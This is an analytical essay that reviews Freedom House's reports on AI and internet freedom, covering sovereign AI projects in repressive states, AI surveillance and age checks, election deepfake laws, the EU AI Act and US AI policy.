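By 2025 many governments wanted AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI models, data and computing used in their countries, and they often paid for domestic models to get it. Vesteinsson and Baker argued in their 2025 essay that repressive governments could use such projects to censor and monitor people and cut them off from the global internet. Most of this is a forecast, and they use words such as "may", "could" and "likely".

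| Country | What happened | What Vesteinsson and Baker expect |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | In early 2025 a state agency released Pathumma, a language model trained to "understand Thai context and culture" | Thai models will probably include the country's limits on political speech, such as criticism of the monarchy |
| United Arab Emirates | In May 2025 the government announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States; US officials had scrutinised G42, the leading Emirati AI company, over apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms | Investment in AI may make surveillance more effective |
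| Russia and Belarus | In June 2025 the two governments launched a plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values" | Domestic AI will probably help to wall off the national internet |
| Iran | In March 2025 a vice president announced a national AI platform, designed to work even if the country loses its connection to the global internet | Domestic AI will probably help to wall off the national internet |

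No sovereign model censored an answer or identified a dissident in any of these events. The repression Vesteinsson and Baker document in these countries relies on other tools. The Emirati government has used spyware against human rights defenders, and Belarus blocked every website hosted abroad before its January 2025 election.

The forecast for Thailand is still fairly safe, because any company there, including a foreign one, has to take the laws on speech into account. Vesteinsson and Baker themselves point out in the Just Security article that Chinese and Vietnamese rules apply to chatbots from domestic and foreign firms alike. So it isn't obvious how much censorship a domestic model adds.

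A domestic chatbot probably gives a government some additional control. Officials can put more pressure on a company whose staff and assets are all in the country, and having a domestic product makes it easier to block foreign ones. Russia has already done this with messaging. Its list of services to keep online includes Max, a state-owned messenger that is full of surveillance features, as Hendrix notes from the 2026 report. A state-approved chatbot could fill the same role, although Vesteinsson and Baker have no example of one that does. Iran's national AI platform was supposedly built for situations like the 2026 blackout, but Vesteinsson's account of the blackout doesn't mention the platform.

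The Just Security article adds that no country is close to full control of its AI. Taiwanese companies make about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has 90 percent of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Many "sovereign" projects run on American or Chinese equipment, and critics call the marketing of such services "sovereignty washing". This dependence only partly weakens the idea that AI sovereignty leads to isolation, because once a government has chips from foreign suppliers, it can run a model on them without any connection to the outside world.

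Democracies are pursuing the same policy. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024, and South Korea is supporting five groups of companies that want to build a competitive Korean model. Vesteinsson and Baker find the economic motives understandable and don't treat sovereignty as repressive in itself. They worry about governments that already censor and spy and that no independent court or press can restrain.

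Other writers are more suspicious of AI sovereignty. Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* traces it to "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine China uses to justify controlling its own internet. It says China now lobbies for AI sovereignty around the world and already exports AI technology to other authoritarian governments. Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, suggests that authoritarian influence may spread through ideas about how to govern AI as well as through propaganda and surveillance. If so, counting exported cameras or chatbots would miss part of that influence. But a South Korean minister who wants a Korean model has many reasons unrelated to China.

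### AI surveillance

Freedom House has less evidence on AI surveillance than on censorship. In a 2023 essay, Funk and colleagues wrote that automated systems search social media for signs of dissent, and that governments combine huge datasets with facial scans to identify and track protesters. They objected that these systems treat everyone as a possible wrongdoer, whereas police normally need a reason to suspect someone. They also warned that people who fear being watched may censor themselves. But the essay has no chapter on surveillance and doesn't count the countries that use AI for it.

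The clearest documented use is in China, where police have tracked protests and gatherings with facial recognition and other technology that traces people's movements, according to Vesteinsson and Baker's Just Security article. They also cite a November 2025 *New York Times* report about a conference in Beijing where companies advertised speech recognition software geared towards ethnic minorities. The advertisements are weaker evidence because they don't show that police bought or used the software.

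The 2026 edition has several new cases of surveillance, but Vesteinsson doesn't say what part AI played in them. The research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian services were checking whether their users had a VPN. In the United States, federal law enforcement extensively monitored online activists mobilising against immigration agents in Minnesota.

Automated analysis of people is more prominent in his chapter on age checks. Ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or put into effect such checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Some platforms estimate a user's age from their behaviour, such as what they search for and how long they have had the account. Others analyse a photograph of the user's face, a method that often misjudges older teenagers and young adults. A company that collects this material to protect children also creates a store of sensitive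 data that a government could demand or a hacker could steal. In October 2025 the social platform Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that may have exposed 70,000 photographs of identity documents that users had sent in to appeal its estimate of their age.

A bill that the Turkish parliament passed in April 2026 would require platforms to check users' ages through e-Devlet, the government's digital identity system, rather than estimate them. This would in effect tie every social media account to a real name, so the authorities would not need AI to find out who had written a post. Turkish courts regularly imprison people for criticising President Erdoğan online.

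## What did the reports ask governments and companies to do?

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) advises governments against requiring age checks such as Turkey's. But the organisation wants more legislation on AI. Its most detailed proposals appear after the essay by Funk and colleagues in the 2023 edition. Many apply older ideas about social media and privacy to AI.

### The 2023 list

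Freedom House mainly wanted governments to write binding rules for AI instead of relying on companies' promises. Companies would have to disclose how they design, test and use their systems, and independent auditors would check those systems. Outsiders usually can't see why a model removed a post or refused to answer a question, so they can't tell political bias from an ordinary error. Regulators would need enough money and technical staff to verify what companies told them.

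People affected by an automated decision would get notice, an explanation, a way to appeal and the option of a human review. If software deleted a post, for example, the platform would tell the writer why, and the writer could ask for a person to review the decision. This would make automated censorship harder to hide, but a government that can order a platform to delete a post can often also forbid it to disclose the deletion.

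Freedom House asked the US Congress to require data minimisation in a federal privacy law, so that companies could collect only the personal information they need for a specific purpose and could not reuse it for another. This would limit surveillance, because a government can't seize or buy records that nobody kept. Freedom House also asked Congress to end American agencies' practice of buying personal data from brokers without a warrant. It noted that data minimisation matters for generative AI, which developers train on material gathered online without people's consent, but it did not say how much of that material would count as necessary.

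Companies had their own list:

- **Human oversight of moderation.** Platforms should not let software remove posts without a chance of meaningful human review. Funk and colleagues warn that software flags too much, especially in slang and in languages other than English.
- **Local expertise.** Companies should employ regional specialists and publish a human rights impact assessment before they take an AI service into a new country.
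- **Export reports.** Firms that sell surveillance or censorship technology abroad should report every year on how they vet customers, and name the countries they sold to.
- **Labels.** AI developers should mark what their systems produce with a cryptographic signature, which lets other people check where a file came from.

Freedom House later became more cautious about labels. Its *Policy Recommendations* (2024) describe watermarking as "not a silver-bullet solution" and warn that tracing a file's origin could endanger human rights defenders. Propagandists can also leave the label out if they run a downloaded model privately, as the Storm-1516 campaign seems to have done.

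In its 2023 list, Freedom House asked democratic governments to pay for anti-censorship tools, digital security training, lawsuits, independent online media and software that detects AI-generated content. That list has no separate section for funders, although the 2024 list names donor institutions among its readers. Freedom House also wanted civil society groups to help write AI rules from the start. Funk and colleagues give a good example of such groups' work from Taiwan, where technology experts investigated website blocking until the authorities admitted that police had sidestepped a requirement for judicial oversight. Freedom House has an interest in this advice because it is a civil society group that depends on donors. The US government stopped funding such work in 2025.

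### The argument against self-regulation

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden administration. Funk and colleagues called self-regulation "an important starting point" but thought a decade of social media had shown its limits.

Funk and colleagues' main evidence was a round of layoffs. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, the company dismissed experts on human rights, regional experts on Africa, Asia and Latin America, and trust and safety experts, who set and enforce rules for users. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitch also cut teams working on areas such as elections, AI ethics or content moderation. Funk and colleagues suspected that companies were counting on AI to replace these people. OpenAI had proposed using ChatGPT to moderate content and even to develop the moderation rules.

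X also stopped sending government removal orders to Lumen, a public database of such orders. This is probably their best example, because it shows how easily a company can withdraw transparency it offered voluntarily. They also say that companies' neglect of moderation inflamed violence online and offline. That may be true, but the layoffs don't prove it, and the essay gives no measurements.

Governments also passed a lot of bad regulation in the same decade. Funk and colleagues themselves counted 22 countries whose laws push platforms to automate removals. They recommend that independent regulators oversee the rules and that judges decide which content is illegal. That could work in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a binding AI law may just give the government another way to censor.

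### Existential risk

In one sentence of the 2023 essay, Funk and colleagues mention existential risk, the danger that future AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They say the debate about it "should not be allowed to overshadow" the damage AI is already doing to internet freedom. They don't argue that the risk is unreal, and they give no evidence that attention to it has reduced attention to censorship.

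Someone who puts catastrophic risk first could reply that people can recover from repression but not from extinction. Bangladesh's score rose after its uprising, but nobody would be left to correct a fatal mistake with AI. Freedom House's method of documenting harms after they happen would also be useless for a harm that can happen only once. The essay doesn't answer this objection. I think it is a good reason to work on catastrophic risk early, but not to neglect present abuses.

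Both programmes call for independent audits and expert regulators, but they would conflict over monitoring. A developer that reads users' conversations to catch someone planning an attack is collecting the kind of data that Freedom House wants companies not to keep.

### Four tests for election rules

At least 11 of the 41 countries with elections in the 2024 edition had issued new rules or guidance on generative AI in campaigns. Funk and colleagues assessed governments' efforts to make election information more reliable by whether those efforts were transparent, engaged meaningfully with local civil society, were implemented independently with democratic oversight, and respected international human rights standards.

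South Korea banned deepfakes in campaign material for the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $39,000). Before that period, campaigns had to label AI-generated material. Under a Taiwanese law of June 2023, candidates can report misleading deepfakes of themselves to social media companies, which remove them if technical experts at law enforcement agencies confirm that AI made them. Funk and colleagues call Taiwan's approach "more proportionate" but don't go through the criteria one by one. Their description of the two laws allows a rough comparison:

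| Test | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Clear dates and penalties; no information on whether regulators publish removal orders | Clear route for complaints; no information on whether anyone publishes the results |
| Civil society | No information on consultation | No information on consultation |
| Independent oversight | Election regulators can order removals | Police experts check the content before removal |
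| Human rights standards | Broad ban with possible prison terms | Limited to misleading deepfakes of the candidate who complains |

The two laws differ most clearly on human rights standards. South Korea's ban would cover even an openly artificial avatar such as Imran Khan's, while Taiwan's law would not. Taiwan's expert check also gives some protection against the liar's dividend, because it should expose a politician who falsely calls a genuine recording AI-generated. But the experts work for the police, and a check that takes several days would be of little use just before an election.

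South Africa did better on civil society and oversight. People could report false information or incitement through a portal that the electoral commission ran with a local group, Media Monitoring Africa. Media, legal and technology experts checked each report against narrow definitions. The commission could then refer the post to the Electoral Court, the platform or the press.

Brazil complicates Freedom House's advice to leave final decisions to judges. In August 2024 a Supreme Court justice blocked X nationwide after it refused to restrict far-right accounts. The justice also threatened to fine people who used VPNs to reach it. A panel of justices upheld the order. Funk and colleagues considered the court's restrictions clearly disproportionate, so they evidently don't think a judge's approval is enough.

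The four tests also do little to show whether a rule works. A law could pass all four without changing how many voters a fake deceives. Funk and colleagues acknowledge that many measures were too new to assess and that researchers lacked the necessary data.

### Deepfake laws in American courts

Freedom House's 2024 recommendations supported labels on political advertisements containing AI-generated material and asked policymakers to consider how to ban deceptive uses, such as inventing a statement by an opponent. By July 2024, at least 19 US state legislatures had passed laws on generative AI in elections. Florida and Michigan required labels on such advertisements, and Michigan also introduced criminal penalties for using unlabelled AI content to deceive voters in the last 90 days of a campaign.

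Such laws can restrict legitimate speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody Kamala Harris ad challenged a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge suspended most of the law in October 2024, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. District courts also blocked most state age checks for social media, according to Vesteinsson, because they burdened some kinds of online content and exempted others. A law aimed only at political deepfakes likewise singles out speech by its content.

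Freedom House recommends keeping restrictions narrow and providing appeals. This helps someone whose post a platform wrongly removes, but not a satirist whose joke only works without a label.

### What changed in 2025

Vesteinsson and Baker wanted AI that governments build or pay for to have safeguards while it was still being developed. The impact assessment described in Freedom House's 2025 list would have a government identify the main risks to human rights, let affected communities comment, write a plan to reduce the risks, and later check whether the plan had worked. The government would also collect only the data the service needed.

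Vesteinsson and Baker also asked firms that supply AI infrastructure and cloud services to carry out human rights due diligence, which means investigating how a customer might use their products to violate people's rights. The two thought this was most important for projects that could restrict speech or expand surveillance.

This proposal partly answers the objection that advice to democracies does nothing about the governments that censor most. Those governments will ignore a Freedom House recommendation, but many of them need foreign chips and cloud services, and suppliers can refuse a contract or attach conditions. The weakness is that Vesteinsson and Baker rely on companies to regulate themselves and don't ask governments to require this. A company with a large contract at stake has an obvious reason to be lenient with the customer.

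Freedom House had also argued in 2023 that democracies should set a good example, because leaders of less free countries cite democracies' bad policies to justify their own. Losing that excuse probably wouldn't make China or Iran censor much less. Freedom House's requests for targeted sanctions and for funding for anti-censorship tools don't depend on such governments changing their minds.

The 2025 list omits the previous year's requests for rules on AI in campaigns. It also omits the previous year's praise for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess risks and give researchers data, and it contains no specific requests to the US Congress. Freedom House doesn't explain these omissions.

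### The EU AI Act

In 2023 Freedom House hoped that the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would become a model for other countries. The law sets stricter duties for riskier systems and bans some uses. At a minimum, Freedom House wanted it to require labels on AI-generated media and assessments of how risky uses affect fundamental rights. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and predictive policing.

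According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated this October, the EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. The transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, took effect on schedule in August 2026. The rights assessments fall under the high-risk rules, so Freedom House will have to wait longer for them.

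ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the amendments also extend restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, while easing obligations for smaller organisations.

Some critics think the delay doesn't go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates, particularly for high-risk systems, and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Vesteinsson and Baker take the opposite view of regulation. They write that human rights safeguards will help sovereign AI projects produce innovation suited to local needs, but they offer no evidence for this. Freedom House's proposal to tailor platforms' obligations to their size is a more practical answer, since a small company can't afford the same audits as Google.

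The public favours regulation more than many governments do. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, report a survey in six countries in which citizens did not favour deregulation. This finding matters politically, but it can't show how much a given rule slows down useful products.

### US policy and the 2026 edition

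Freedom House based its hopes for the United States partly on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Funk and colleagues had also asked Congress for binding legislation, because a president can revoke an executive order.

Congress did pass a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes distributing intimate images of people without their consent. Its rules on removing such images took effect in May 2026. Vesteinsson welcomes the criminal ban but says civil society groups are concerned that the removal rules lack safeguards against false complaints, which someone could use to get a lawful image taken down. The notice and appeal procedures that Freedom House recommended in 2023 would reduce that danger.

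Vesteinsson finds that governments elsewhere have also moved towards laws aimed at particular harms. Britain extended its law on intimate images to cover people who use AI tools to make them, and investigated X's Grok service after the platform failed to remove such material. Australia applied its age checks to some AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. He generally approves of targeting concrete problems, but the arrests in Mexico and the three-hour removal deadline in India show that laws with a narrow purpose can still be abused.

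The newest recommendation on AI concerns agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Freedom House wants policymakers to put internet freedom at the centre of decisions about agents, Hendrix and Jahangir report. At the launch, Jennifer Brody, who works on policy at Freedom House, contrasted this with adding protections later, according to Hendrix's summary. So far the recommendation is a general principle without a specific proposal. If an agent gathers the news for someone and a government makes its developer exclude certain outlets, the reader won't see a blocked page that would show something is missing. A useful rule would have to require the developer to disclose what it had left out.
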